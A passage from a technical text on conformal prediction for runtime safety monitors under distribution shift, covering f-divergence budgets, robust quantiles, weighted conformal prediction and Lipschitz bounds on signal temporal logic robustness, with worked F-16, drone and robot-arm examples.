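No sample from the future distribution exists before the first deployment, or when conditions will keep changing afterwards. Cauchois and colleagues propose using the variation within the calibration data to guide the choice of budget, reasoning that future data may shift at least as much as one part of the present data differs from the rest. They work with inputs and labels, and assume that a shift changes how often each input occurs. For a trajectory, the input could be the starting state, the wind speed or the part of the flight the monitor has observed.

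Their first procedure looks for groups of inputs on which the bound fails too often:

1. Choose the smallest group to protect, for example a third of the data.
2. Draw many random directions in the space of inputs. Each direction defines a set of slabs, which contain the inputs whose projection onto the direction lies between two limits.
3. For a candidate threshold and each direction, find the slab with the lowest coverage among those that contain at least a third of the data.
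4. Choose the smallest threshold for which this lowest coverage is at least $1-\delta$ in most directions, for example 95% of them.
5. Convert the threshold into a budget, namely the largest $\epsilon$ whose robust quantile does not exceed it.

Suppose a third of a drone's simulated flights are windy, and a threshold with 80% overall coverage covers 90% of the calm flights and 60% of the windy ones. The procedure raises the threshold until it covers 80% of the windy flights. If it then covers 97% of the calm flights, overall coverage is 91.3%. The budget is the smallest divergence that can lower coverage from 91.3% to 80%, which is 0.113 for total variation, 0.061 for Kullback-Leibler and 0.162 for chi-square with $f(z)=(z-1)^2$.

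All three budgets give the same threshold, so the choice of divergence does not affect the bound here. It only determines which other shifts the bound covers. The total variation distance between the windy flights and all flights is 0.67, much larger than the budget. The threshold still protects against a deployment in which every flight is windy, because the procedure checked that coverage directly.

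The theorem of Cauchois and colleagues guarantees this protection only approximately. Coverage can miss the target by an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of calibration points. The error is larger for small groups and complicated families of groups. The theorem covers most directions drawn from the chosen distribution, but not all, because searching for the worst slab becomes intractable when the inputs have many dimensions.

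A second procedure replaces the random directions with one estimated direction. It uses half of the data to fit a linear regression of the score on the inputs, and takes the fitted direction as the one in which scores grow fastest. It then uses the other half to set the threshold so that every large enough group along that direction has the target coverage. This is faster, but the proof that it finds the worst direction needs strong assumptions, including that the same direction is the worst one for every threshold. That assumption holds, for example, when the inputs are normally distributed and the noise increases along one direction.

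Cauchois and colleagues call their method well motivated but heuristic, and they leave open how much robustness is right. In their synthetic experiment, they drew 5000 directions, protected coverage on groups of at least a third of the data, and shifted the mean of one of ten inputs by two standard deviations. The robust sets kept their coverage over a reasonably wide range of model errors, and they were only slightly larger than the ordinary sets when the model was correct. On the image test sets mentioned earlier, three versions of the approach gave similar coverage, even though the shift there is unlikely to have the structure the procedures assume.

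In experiments on nine regression data sets, the chi-square budget was fixed at 0.01, about the median divergence of the artificial shifts. Average coverage rose above the 95% target on five data sets where the ordinary method had missed it. The reported divergences were 0.02 to 0.05 for four of these data sets and 3.65 for the fifth. All five exceed the budget, so the theorem did not guarantee these results.

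When the data come from a simulator, the main weakness of the approach is that they contain only the variation someone programmed into it. In the F-16 example, the noise is independent from step to step, so the heights up to time 100 give no information about the forecast error. If the forecast is perfect and the path is level, every group of flights has the same distribution of scores. The procedure would then find low coverage in a group only by chance and would return a budget near zero, but the uncorrected bound covers only 69% of flights under the wider noise.

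The procedure should work better for the robot arm, because its starting positions vary by 20 centimetres in the simulator and the shift is only 1 centimetre. If the score changes smoothly with the starting position, a threshold that covers every large slab of starting positions should also cover the displaced square. But nearly 10% of the deployed runs start outside the simulated square, and the calibration data contain no evidence about them.

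An engineer can make this approach more informative by varying more simulator parameters, including ones with well-known values, such as mass, friction and noise level. The variation across runs then represents the engineer's uncertainty about the real system. As in the derivation from known differences, the engineer chooses the ranges by judgement about the system.

### The budget as a tuning parameter

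Zhao and colleagues suggest that $\epsilon$ can serve as a tuning parameter in practice, as in robust control, and the 2025 paper repeats the point. In robust control, an engineer chooses how far the real system may differ from the model and designs a controller that works for every system within that distance. A larger distance gives more protection but usually worse performance. The comparison is useful but limited, because the distance in robust control often corresponds to physical tolerances, such as a mass up to 10% above its nominal value, while a total variation of 0.05 has no such meaning on its own.

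The engineer can calculate the largest shift for which the certificate still holds instead of choosing $\epsilon$ first. In the earlier example with 9 violations in 1000 simulator runs, the simulator's true violation rate is at most 1.87% with 99% confidence. The deployed system then violates the formula at most 5% of the time if the total variation is at most $0.05-0.0187 = 0.031$, or if the Kullback-Leibler divergence is at most 0.018. The 99% confidence concerns only the simulator's violation rate, so the engineer can try any number of values of $\epsilon$ without weakening it.

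These limits can be translated into physical changes:

- If the runs were F-16 flights and only the noise changed, a total variation of 0.031 over the whole flight would allow the standard deviation to rise from 3 to about 3.02 feet. The Kullback-Leibler limit would allow about 3.04 feet.
- If they were runs of the robot arm and only the starting position of the box changed, the total variation limit would allow a displacement of about 3 millimetres in each coordinate.

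An engineer can check whether a box always starts within 3 millimetres of its intended range, but nobody can check a total variation of 0.031 by inspection. The F-16 limits are so narrow that a certificate based on the whole trajectory would probably not hold for a real aircraft. The engineer would then have to use a budget on the score or collect deployment runs.

Tuning becomes a problem when the engineer adjusts $\epsilon$ until the monitor gives enough "safe" verdicts. The theorem still holds for the chosen value, but the engineer has no evidence that the shift in deployment stays within it. To avoid this, the engineer can fix $\epsilon$ from tolerances or deployment data before looking at the verdicts, and report it with the failure probability.

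## How conservative the bounds become

A larger budget covers more shifts but raises the robust quantile. The monitor then subtracts more from every forecast and gives fewer "safe" verdicts. Beyond a certain budget the robust quantile is infinite, so no flight gets a "safe" verdict.

### When the bound is infinite

Let $q = g^{-1}(1-\delta)$ be the simulator coverage that the correction requires. The robust quantile is the calibration score at rank $\lceil (K+1)q\rceil$, and it is finite only if this rank is at most $K$. Solving for $K$ gives

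$$K\ \geq\ \frac{q}{1-q}.$$

Zhao and colleagues give this value, rounded up, as the minimum number of calibration runs. Hashemi and colleagues require more than the rounded value, which is one run more than necessary.

If $q = 1$, no number of runs is enough. To see when this happens, suppose a fraction $u$ of simulated scores lies above the threshold. By the two-outcome formula, a shift that raises this fraction to $\delta$ has a divergence of at least

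$$(1-u)\,f\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{1-u}\right) + u\,f\!\left(\frac{\delta}{u}\right).$$

As the threshold rises, $u$ approaches zero and the left term approaches $f(1-\delta)$. With $v = \delta/u$, the right term equals $\delta\, f(v)/v$, and $v$ grows without limit. For total variation, $f(v)/v$ approaches ½, so both terms approach $\delta/2$ and their sum approaches $\delta$. A budget of $\delta$ or more therefore permits the shift at every threshold. Physically, a fraction $\delta$ of deployed flights could develop a fault that produces larger scores than any simulated flight, and no finite threshold protects against that.

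For the Kullback-Leibler and chi-square divergences, $f(v)/v$ has no upper limit. The sum then exceeds any budget once $u$ is small enough, so $q$ is always below 1. Only the number of runs therefore limits the budget for these two, although Zhao and colleagues write that the condition $q = 1$ constrains the permitted shift for f-divergences more generally.

The table shows the total variation case for $\delta = 0.2$. The last column gives the number of feet that the direct method, with plenty of calibration runs, subtracts from a perfect forecast. This column uses the level flight path with five uncertain heights and 3 feet of noise.

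| Budget $\epsilon$ | Quantile level $q$ | Minimum $K$ | Rank with $K=2000$ | Feet subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 4 | 1601 | 5.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.85 | 6 | 1701 | 5.6 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 9 | 1801 | 6.1 |
| 0.15 | 0.95 | 19 | 1901 | 7.0 |
| 0.17 | 0.97 | 33 | 1941 | 7.5 |
| 0.18 | 0.98 | 49 | 1961 | 7.9 |
| 0.19 | 0.99 | 99 | 1981 | 8.6 |
| 0.20 | 1 | none | none | infinite |

*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* describes the correction as one for moderate distribution shifts. Under total variation, "moderate" means that the shift must be smaller than the failure probability.

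The number of feet grows slowly at first because normal noise rarely produces extreme scores. In the invented system with misleading forecasts, however, 96% of simulated scores are at most 2 and the rest are 10, so the robust quantile stays at 2 until the budget passes 0.16 and then jumps to 10.

The minimum $K$ also guarantees coverage only on average over calibration sets. With a budget of 0.19 and 99 runs, the threshold is the largest of the 99 scores, and it reaches the required simulator coverage of 0.99 for only 63% of calibration sets. Raising that share to 95% requires 299 runs.

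Under the other two divergences, the minimum $K$ is always finite but can be very large. The next table again uses $\delta = 0.2$. The same number doesn't correspond to the same shift in both columns.

| Budget | Minimum $K$, Kullback-Leibler | Minimum $K$, chi-square |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.2 | 28 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 144 | 20 |
| 1 | 1,807 | 33 |
| 2 | about 269,000 | 58 |

The number of runs required under a Kullback-Leibler budget grows exponentially with the budget. For $\delta = 0.2$, each additional 0.46 of budget multiplies the number of runs by about ten. Under a chi-square budget, the number grows roughly in proportion to $\epsilon/\delta^2$. The exponential growth matters most when the failure probability $\delta$ is small. With $\delta = 0.001$, ordinary conformal prediction needs 999 runs. A chi-square budget of 0.01 raises this to about 12,000, and a Kullback-Leibler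 budget of 0.01 raises it to about 60 million.

No finite Kullback-Leibler or chi-square budget covers the robot arm's trajectories, because some boxes in deployment start where no simulated box does. The divergence between the score distributions may still be finite, because a displaced box can produce a score that also occurs in simulation, but the engineer can't tell from the starting positions whether it is.

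The engineer could instead widen the simulator's range from 0.4–0.6 to 0.39–0.61, which covers every displacement of up to 1 centimetre. The ratio of the deployed to the simulated density is then 1.21 wherever a deployed box can start. The chi-square divergence of the starting positions is that ratio minus 1, or 0.21, so the required level is 0.923. Total variation with the original range requires only 0.8975.

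### Which bound is tight

Cauchois and colleagues prove that, among all score distributions within the budget, the highest $(1-\delta)$-quantile equals the simulator's quantile at level $q$. Any lower threshold fails for some permitted score distribution.

The direct bound is also tight for a budget on trajectories, even though its proof uses the data processing inequality, which can be loose. Let $\bar r(s)$ be the ratio of the worst permitted score distribution to the simulator's score distribution at score $s$. Multiplying the simulator probability of each trajectory $x$ by $\bar r(R(x))$ gives a trajectory distribution whose scores follow the worst permitted distribution. Because the ratio depends on the trajectory only through its score, the f-divergence of this trajectory distribution from $\mathcal{D}_0$ equals the f-divergence between the two score distributions. The new trajectory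 distribution is therefore within the budget, and no smaller constant works for all trajectory distributions within the budget.

This tightness holds for one score, one predictor and the full set of distributions within the budget, but how close the bound is to what a particular deployed system needs depends on the kind of shift. With the F-16 budget of 0.142, coverage without any shift would be $1885/2001 = 0.942$. Suppose a random 14.2% of deployed flights develop a fault with a larger score than any simulated flight, and the others fly as in the simulator. Coverage is then $0.942\times 0.858 = 0.808$, less than one percentage point above the target. The correction is therefore barely conservative for sudden faults of this kind, but it is more conservative for wider noise.

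### Where the slack comes from

The level path with five uncertain heights and a perfect forecast shows how much each source of slack adds. All rows use $\delta = 0.2$ and assume plenty of calibration runs.

| Threshold | Feet subtracted | Coverage, noise 3 feet | Coverage, noise 3.5 feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, no correction | 5.1 | 80% | 69% |
| Direct, exactly enough for this shift | 6.0 | 89% | 80% |
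| Direct, Kullback-Leibler budget 0.053 | 6.2 | 91% | 82% |
| Direct, total variation budget 0.117 | 6.3 | 92% | 84% |
| Direct, total variation budget 0.142 | 6.8 | 94% | 88% |
| Variant I, total variation budget 0.142 | 7.5 | 97% | 92% |
| Direct, total variation budget 0.186 | 8.3 | 99% | 96% |

The budgets of 0.053 and 0.117 are the true divergences between the two score distributions, so the bound rises from 6.0 to 6.2 or 6.3 feet only because it guards against a worse shift than the real one. The worst shift within a total variation of 0.117 would lower coverage by 11.7 points at the threshold. The real shift, to wider noise, lowers it by at most 11.5 points, at a threshold of about 4.5 feet, and by only 8 points at 6.3 feet. The published budget of 0.142 is an estimate, and using it adds another half foot.

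The budget of 0.186 is the total variation between the two distributions of the last five heights. An engineer who knows the noise levels but not the scores would have to use this budget, and so would subtract 2 feet more than with the true score divergence. The score divergence is smaller because only the largest drop affects the score, while most of the difference between the two noise levels is in how widely the heights scatter, including upwards.

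Variant I adds slack because it bounds the size of the error in every direction. The slack is less than a foot with one state variable, but it grows with the number of variables. Suppose a drone's forecast errors at one future step are independent and normal, with a standard deviation of 1 metre in each of three coordinates. At a simulator coverage of 0.942, the direct bound on height subtracts 1.6 metres, while Variant I's error ball has a radius of 2.7 metres. With six such variables, the radius would be 3.5 metres.

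Taking the worst case separately for each predicate makes the bounds more conservative. The robot arm must either keep its distance from the inspector or move slowly. Suppose the forecast satisfies each condition by 0.1, and the ball has radius 0.12. Variant I lowers both margins to −0.02, so the verdict is inconclusive. But no state in the ball has both errors at their maximum. The worst state lowers each margin by $0.12/\sqrt 2 \approx 0.085$, so at least one condition holds by at least 0.015 everywhere in the ball. A monitor that minimises the robustness over the whole set at once, as the formula in the reinforcement learning case study does, would return "safe", but it would have to solve a harder optimisation problem at runtime.

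A poor predictor can have a larger effect than all of this. Suppose the network's forecast errors have a standard deviation of 4 feet at each step, independent of the noise. The scores then have a combined spread of 5 feet in the simulator and 5.3 feet in deployment, and the smallest sufficient threshold rises from 6.0 to 9.1 feet. The total variation between the score distributions falls from 0.117 to about 0.047, because the network's errors hide much of the change in noise. The robust quantile is 9.2 feet, so the correction for shift is almost exact, but the monitor is much less useful because its threshold is so much larger.

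### How the choice of divergence matters

For rare failures, the choice of divergence can decide whether a certificate exists. Suppose 1% of simulated runs violate the formula and the Kullback-Leibler budget is 0.05. The highest possible violation rate $v$ in deployment solves

$$v\ln\frac{v}{0.01} + (1-v)\ln\frac{1-v}{0.99} = 0.05,$$

which gives $v = 5.5\%$. Pinsker's inequality turns the same budget into a total variation of at most 0.158 and a violation rate of at most 16.8%. Both bounds are valid, but the second is three times as high. A shift that raises the violation rate from 1% to 16.8% has a Kullback-Leibler divergence of at least 0.33, more than six times the budget. The conversion therefore guards against shifts that the original assumption already excludes.

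The table gives worst-case deployment rates for several simulator rates, treating the simulator rate as known. The chi-square budget of 0.10 is assumed separately rather than derived from the Kullback-Leibler budget.

| Violation rate in the simulator | Kullback-Leibler 0.05 | Same budget through Pinsker | Chi-square 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.3% | 15.9% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 5.5% | 16.8% | 4.1% |
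| 5% | 13.2% | 20.8% | 11.9% |
| 20% | 33.5% | 35.8% | 32.6% |

At a violation rate of 20%, bounding the shifted rate directly or through Pinsker's inequality makes little difference. At 0.1%, the bound through Pinsker's inequality is seven times as high as the direct one, because it uses total variation, which adds the same 15.8 percentage points to every rate.

The same effect appears in the F-16 example when the engineer asks for 95% coverage instead of 80%. The exact threshold for the wider noise is then 8.1 feet. For this shift, the robust quantile is 8.9 feet if the budget is the true Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.053, but infinite if the budget is the true total variation of 0.117, because 0.117 exceeds $\delta = 0.05$.

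Kullback-Leibler and chi-square budgets are therefore preferable for small failure probabilities, but only if the engineer can justify them from knowledge of the system. If a deployed system may fail in ways the simulator never produces, the looseness of the total variation bound is warranted.

### Comparing three predictors

Zhao and colleagues compared three predictors for the drone swarm. They estimated a total variation budget for each network and used the largest, 0.217, for all three. With $\delta = 0.3$ and 500 calibration runs, the robust quantile is the 460th smallest score, so coverage without a shift would be about 92%. The guarantee under the worst permitted shift is 70%.

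They ran the experiment once, with 100 test flights. The intervals below are 95% Wilson confidence intervals for the direct method's coverage.

| Predictor | Measured coverage | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 78% | 69% to 85% |
| Convolutional network | 69% | 59% to 77% |
| Transformer | 87% | 79% to 92% |

The 69% doesn't contradict the guarantee. If the true coverage were exactly 70%, 69 or fewer of 100 test flights would be covered with probability 0.45. The result doesn't confirm the guarantee either, since it is also compatible with a true coverage of 62%. If the three test sets were independent, the 18-point gap between the transformer and the convolutional network would be about three standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. The LSTM differs from each of the others by 9 points, or about one and a half standard errors. Showing a difference of that size clearly would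 take about 400 test flights per predictor.

The transformer had high coverage even though it was the least accurate of the three predictors, so higher coverage doesn't indicate a better predictor here. Its coverage may be high because large forecast errors hide part of the shift, as they do in the F-16 calculation.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that better predictors lead to tighter verification results. The transformer's results support this, but those of the other two networks are inconclusive. The convolutional network had slightly lower average errors than the LSTM, yet its Variant I radius for the first drone at the last time step was larger. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the scaling constants.

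Average error is also the wrong measure, because the robust quantile depends on the upper tail of the scores. For example, a predictor whose scores are normal with standard deviation 1 has the same mean squared error as one whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 on 95% of flights and 3.9 on the rest, but their upper tails differ.

| Total variation budget, $\delta=0.2$ | Quantile level | Normal scores | Scores with rare large errors |
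|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| 0.142 | 0.942 | 1.57 | 0.88 |
| 0.19 | 0.99 | 2.33 | 3.29 |

The predictor with rare large errors gives the better bound at the F-16 budget and the worse one at a budget of 0.19. An engineer should therefore choose the budget before comparing predictors, and compare them at the corrected quantile level. Hashemi and colleagues train their surrogate at that level for the same reason.

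### What can still be tightened

Cauchois and colleagues' result is an equality, so no method can lower the robust quantile for the same score and set of shifts. Work from 2026 improves other parts of the procedure or measures its limits.

Rounding the rank up leaves a small excess, at most 0.0005 for 2000 runs. *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) defines a randomised quantile, which uses a random number to choose between neighbouring ranks. Applied to the robust level, this removes the excess. It can also give a finite bound below the minimum $K$. With a budget of 0.19 and 50 runs, it does so with probability 0.51, while the ordinary rule always gives an infinite bound. However, few engineers would want a safety monitor to depend on a random draw, and the guarantee would still hold only on average.

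Another option is to keep the ordinary threshold and accept a weaker guarantee. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that a total variation of at most $\rho$ lowers guaranteed coverage by at most $\rho$. It also gives a version for a single calibration set, which subtracts a further $\sqrt{\ln(2/\beta)/(2K)}$ and holds with probability $1-\beta$. For the F-16, with its budget of 0.142 and $\beta = 0.01$, this guarantees 62% coverage. Using the exact beta distribution of coverage instead raises the guarantee to 64%, so part of the loss in such bounds comes from the convenient formula rather than the shift.

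*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) compared several corrections on ImageNet-C, a set of images with artificial corruptions of increasing severity. These corrections don't measure the shift with an f-divergence, but they face the same trade-off. Ordinary conformal prediction failed at every severity. The most robust correction kept its guarantee for a single calibration set at severities 1 and 2 under all three corruptions tested, and all methods got worse as the severity grew. A fixed budget eventually became too small for the shift, and a larger budget made the prediction sets larger. To get a smaller bound with the same protection, an engineer has to assume more about the shift than its size.

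## Bounds based on likelihood ratios and transport distances

An f-divergence budget limits the size of a shift but doesn't specify its cause, and engineers often know something about the cause. If deployment is windier than the simulator but the aircraft responds to wind in the same way, they can reweight the simulator runs to match the real wind conditions. If a robot's table stands 1 centimetre higher than in the simulator, they can add 1 centimetre to the bound. Either adjustment can give a useful bound where a total variation budget gives an infinite one.

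### Weighted conformal prediction

In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues replaced the ordinary quantile with a weighted one. Let $Z$ be the part of a run whose distribution changes, such as the wind speed, the starting state or the states observed so far. They assume covariate shift, meaning that runs with the same $Z$ have the same distribution of scores in the simulator and in deployment. The weight $w(z)$ is the density of $Z$ at $z$ in deployment divided by its density in the simulator, so a value that is twice as common in deployment has weight 2.

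Calibration run $i$ has input $Z^{(i)}$, and the deployed run has input $Z^{(0)}$. The weighted method gives score $i$ the probability $p_i$ and the appended $\infty$ the probability $p_\infty$:

$$p_i=\frac{w(Z^{(i)})}{\sum_{j=1}^K w(Z^{(j)})+w(Z^{(0)})},\qquad p_\infty=\frac{w(Z^{(0)})}{\sum_{j=1}^K w(Z^{(j)})+w(Z^{(0)})}.$$

The bound $C_w$ is the smallest score $c$ for which the calibration scores up to $c$ have a total probability of at least $1-\delta$. If the total probability of all $K$ scores is less than $1-\delta$, the bound is infinite. With equal weights, every score has probability $1/(K+1)$ and $C_w$ is the ordinary conformal bound.

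To see why this works, suppose the engineer has all $K+1$ runs but has lost track of which one came from deployment. If run $i$ did, the joint density is the product of the simulator densities of all the runs, multiplied by $w(Z^{(i)})$. Only the weight depends on $i$, so run $i$ is the deployed one with probability proportional to its weight. The deployed score is then at most the weighted quantile of all $K+1$ scores with probability at least $1-\delta$. Replacing the deployed score with $\infty$ doesn't affect this, for the same reason as in the ordinary proof.

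Suppose 80% of simulated flights are calm and 20% are windy, while deployed flights are half calm and half windy. A calm flight then has weight $0.5/0.8=0.625$ and a windy one has weight $0.5/0.2=2.5$. The table shows ten calibration flights, sorted by score.

| Score (feet) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | calm | calm | calm | calm | calm | calm | calm | windy | calm | windy |
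| Weight | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 2.5 | 0.625 | 2.5 |
| Running total | 0.625 | 1.25 | 1.875 | 2.5 | 3.125 | 3.75 | 4.375 | 6.875 | 7.5 | 10 |

For $\delta=0.2$ the ordinary bound is the 9th smallest score, 5.5 feet. If the next deployed flight is calm, the weights sum to 10.625, and the running total reaches 80% of that, 8.5, at 7.0 feet. If the next flight is windy, the weights sum to 12.5, and the running total only just reaches the threshold of 10, also at 7.0 feet. The correction can also lower the bound. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that the quantile shrinks when the shift makes easy inputs more common.

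### What a few large weights do

If 60% of the deployed flights were windy, the weights would be 0.5 and 3. For a windy flight the total would be 13, and all ten calibration scores together would have a probability of only 0.77, so the bound would be infinite. In general, the bound is finite only if

$$w(Z^{(0)})\ \leq\ \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\sum_{j=1}^K w(Z^{(j)}).$$

The weights average 1 over simulator runs, so their sum is close to $K$. With 2000 runs, the deployed flight's weight can be at most about 500 for $\delta=0.2$ and about 2 for $\delta=0.001$.

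Large weights also make the bound depend on a few runs. Tibshirani and colleagues estimate the effective sample size with a rule of thumb, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For the ten flights above, the effective sample size is $100/15.625=6.4$. Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1503 noise measurements from aircraft wing sections, each with five input variables. They set a 90% coverage target and made certain inputs more common in the test data. Over 5000 random splits, ordinary intervals covered 82.2% of the shifted test points on average and weighted intervals covered 90.8%. The coverage of the weighted intervals varied more between splits. When they ran the ordinary method without a shift on a calibration set reduced to the effective sample size, its coverage varied by about as much, so the smaller effective sample explains the extra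 variation.

In the F-16 example, suppose $Z$ is the 101 heights observed up to time 100. When the noise changes from 3 to 3.5 feet, about 1% of the simulated flights, or roughly 20 of 2000, carry half of the total weight. The weights wouldn't help even with more flights, because the noise on the last five heights also changes and covariate shift doesn't hold. That noise is independent of the earlier heights, so with a perfect forecast and enough runs, the weighted bound would be about the same as the ordinary one.

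The method also needs every deployed input to be possible in the simulator, because no weight on the simulated runs can represent the robot arm's boxes that start outside the simulated square. Better estimates of the weights don't remove this requirement. *KMM-CP* (2026), which estimates weights by kernel mean matching, restates it as a condition of the coverage theorem. With the wider simulated range of 0.39 to 0.61, boxes inside the deployed square get a weight of 1.21, the density ratio, and boxes outside it get 0. Weighting then amounts to discarding the runs with boxes outside the deployed square, which leaves about 1240 of 1500.

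If the engineer knows the deployment distribution of the inputs and the simulator is fast, the simplest solution is to run it on inputs drawn from that distribution and use the ordinary method. Weights are more useful when the simulator is slow, the runs are already recorded, or one set of runs has to be used for several sites with different weather.

### When the weights are estimates

The engineer usually has to estimate $w$ from a sample of deployment inputs. This sample doesn't need scores, so weather records could be enough for the wind example. Tibshirani and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish deployment inputs from calibration inputs. If $\hat p(z)$ is its estimated probability that $z$ came from deployment, then $\hat p(z)/(1-\hat p(z))$ is proportional to the weight, and the unknown constant cancels in $p_i$. In their experiment, average coverage was 91.0% with both logistic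 regression and random forests. This was an easy case because the shift had exactly the form that logistic regression assumes. They limited the random forest's probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99 because about 2% would otherwise have been exactly 1 and produced infinite weights.

The coverage guarantee survives estimation only with a deduction. Scale the estimated weights $\hat w$ so that they average 1 over simulator runs. They then describe some deployment distribution exactly, and the method has coverage of at least $1-\delta$ for that distribution. The real deployment distribution differs from it by a total variation of $\frac12\mathbb{E}|\hat w(Z)-w(Z)|$, where the average is over simulator runs. Coverage in deployment is therefore at least

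$$1-\delta-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,|\hat w(Z)-w(Z)|.$$

Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, attributes this bound to Lihua Lei and Emmanuel Candès. If the engineer thinks 40% of deployed flights are windy and the true share is 50%, the error is 0.1, and an 80% guarantee drops to 70%. The engineer doesn't know the true weights, so they have to assume the size of the deduction.

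Pournaderi's main example has a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the training data and about 1% of the test population. Its members have a weight of 21 and everyone else 0.99. An engineer could clip the weights, cutting large ones down to a fixed limit. With a limit of 0.99, all weights are equal and the method is the ordinary one. By the formula above, this lowers guaranteed coverage by at most one percentage point, because the shift affects only 1% of the population. That may be a good trade for $\delta=0.05$, but not for $\delta=0.001$, where one percentage point is ten times the allowed failure probability.

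These guarantees hold on average over calibration sets. For a single set with weights of at most $B$, older bounds give $K$ runs an effective sample size of $K/B$, which is 95 for 2000 runs in Pournaderi's example. He proves a bound whose leading term depends instead on the average weight in the fraction $\delta$ of the test population with the largest weights. For $\delta=0.05$ that average is 5.2, so the effective sample size is about 385. With weights up to 4, a 5% failure probability and 95% confidence in the calibration set, his bound based on $B$ alone still needs about 1100 runs to be useful.

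### Weights for learned STL classifiers

*Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies weighted conformal prediction to STL formulas learned from data. Each training example is a complete trajectory with a label, such as "normal" (+1) or "anomalous" (−1), and the goal is to find a formula that is true for the normal trajectories and false for the others. The learning starts with TLINet, which is differentiable and optimises a formula's structure and numerical parameters together. One formula learned from naval data requires the coordinate $x$ to be at most 38.6 at some time from 25 to 26 and $y$ to be at least 24.1 from time 11 to 12.

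The procedure has four steps:

1. Learn a formula from the training trajectories.
2. Estimate density ratios using a small set of deployment trajectories. They map each trajectory to a vector of $p$ numbers and measure its distance to the $k$th nearest neighbour among the training trajectories and among the deployment trajectories. The weight is the first distance divided by the second, raised to the power $p$. They then scale the weights to average 1 over the deployment set and clip them to a fixed range.
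3. Refine the formula. The loss is the error on the training set, plus a weighted error on the deployment set, plus a penalty for differences between the robustness distributions of the two sets. Refinement stops when the effective sample size hardly changes any more.
4. Calibrate on separate trajectories from the training distribution. The score is $-Y\rho^\phi(X,0)$, where $Y$ is the label, so a confident wrong classification has a large positive score. The threshold $T$ is the weighted quantile of these scores.

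The classifier outputs a set of labels, which contains +1 if the robustness is at least $-T$ and −1 if the robustness is at most $T$. When $T$ is positive, a trajectory with robustness between $-T$ and $T$ gets both labels, so the output is inconclusive.

The power $p$ makes the weights very sensitive to distance. If $p=10$ and a trajectory is twice as far from its training neighbours as from its deployment neighbours, its weight before scaling is $2^{10}=1024$. Clipping is then almost unavoidable, and the clipping range affects the threshold. Wang and colleagues also prove that weights turn an average over training trajectories into an average over deployment trajectories, but the loss in their refinement step puts the weights on the deployment trajectories, which already have the right distribution. This may affect the formula's accuracy, but it doesn't invalidate the calibration.

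Wang and colleagues state the coverage guarantee only for the exact density ratio. When they estimate the ratio, the deduction above applies, but they don't bound it. Their quantile also omits the probability mass at $\infty$. With 20 equally weighted calibration runs and $\delta=0.05$, this selects the 19th smallest score instead of the 20th, which lowers average coverage from 95.2% to 90.5%. The difference is small with many runs and moderate weights.

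They tested the method on a naval surveillance data set and on VIMA, a simulated robot task in which an arm places a block in a basket without crossing a marked boundary. The table shows the misclassification rates on deployment data.

| Classifier | Naval | VIMA | Training time, naval and VIMA (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refined formula | 0.07 | 0.015 | 16 and 15 |
| TLINet trained on deployment data | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 38 and 45 |
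| Recurrent neural network | 0.025 | 0.08 | 19 and 23 |

The refined formula comes close to the one trained directly on deployment data. For the training distribution, the paper reports rates of 1.25 and 8.55, which can't be fractions and are probably percentages. It reports no deployment error rate for the formula before refinement, so the size of the improvement is unclear. Refinement made the label sets clearly smaller on the naval data and slightly smaller on VIMA. But after refinement, weighted and ordinary conformal prediction gave almost the same results, so the experiments support the refinement more than the weights.

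Wang and colleagues guarantee that the set contains a trajectory's true label with the required probability. This does not bound the probability of a violation. The guarantee can hold even if every ship in a fleet behaves anomalously, because the classifier only has to recognise the anomalies. The covariate shift assumption is also easier to accept here than in runtime monitoring. If the label depends only on the complete trajectory, runs with the same trajectory have the same label under both distributions. A runtime monitor's input $Z$ is only the prefix, so covariate shift means that the future given each prefix has the same distribution as in the simulator. Unmodelled friction or noise would violate this assumption.

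### How much a displacement changes robustness

Some shifts move every trajectory slightly. Density ratios and f-divergences treat two trajectories that differ by a millimetre as different outcomes, but STL robustness hardly changes between them. Let $L$ be a Lipschitz constant that holds for every predicate function in $\phi$, so that $|h(\zeta)-h(\zeta')|\leq L\|\zeta-\zeta'\|$ for any two states. For a height or a distance to a fixed point, $L=1$. For two trajectories $x$ and $x'$, let $\Delta=\max_s\|x_s-x'_s\|$ be the largest distance between their states at any time the formula uses. Then

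$$|\rho^\phi(x,\tau)-\rho^\phi(x',\tau)|\ \leq\ L\Delta.$$

The proof follows the grammar. For a predicate, the inequality is the definition of $L$. The formula True has the same robustness on both trajectories. Negation changes the sign of both values, so their difference keeps its size. For a conjunction, let $a$ and $b$ be the robustness of the two parts on $x$, and $a'$ and $b'$ their robustness on $x'$. If $a\leq a'+L\Delta$ and $b\leq b'+L\Delta$, then

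$$\min(a,b)\ \leq\ \min(a'+L\Delta,\ b'+L\Delta)\ =\ \min(a',b')+L\Delta.$$

Exchanging $x$ and $x'$ gives the inequality in the other direction. The same argument works for minima and maxima over any finite number of values. For bounded formulas in discrete time, "until" is a maximum of such minima, so the inequality holds for every such formula. It doesn't hold for STREL formulas whose links depend on the agents' positions. In the earlier example with four robots, a move of 0.1 broke a link and lowered the robustness by 1.

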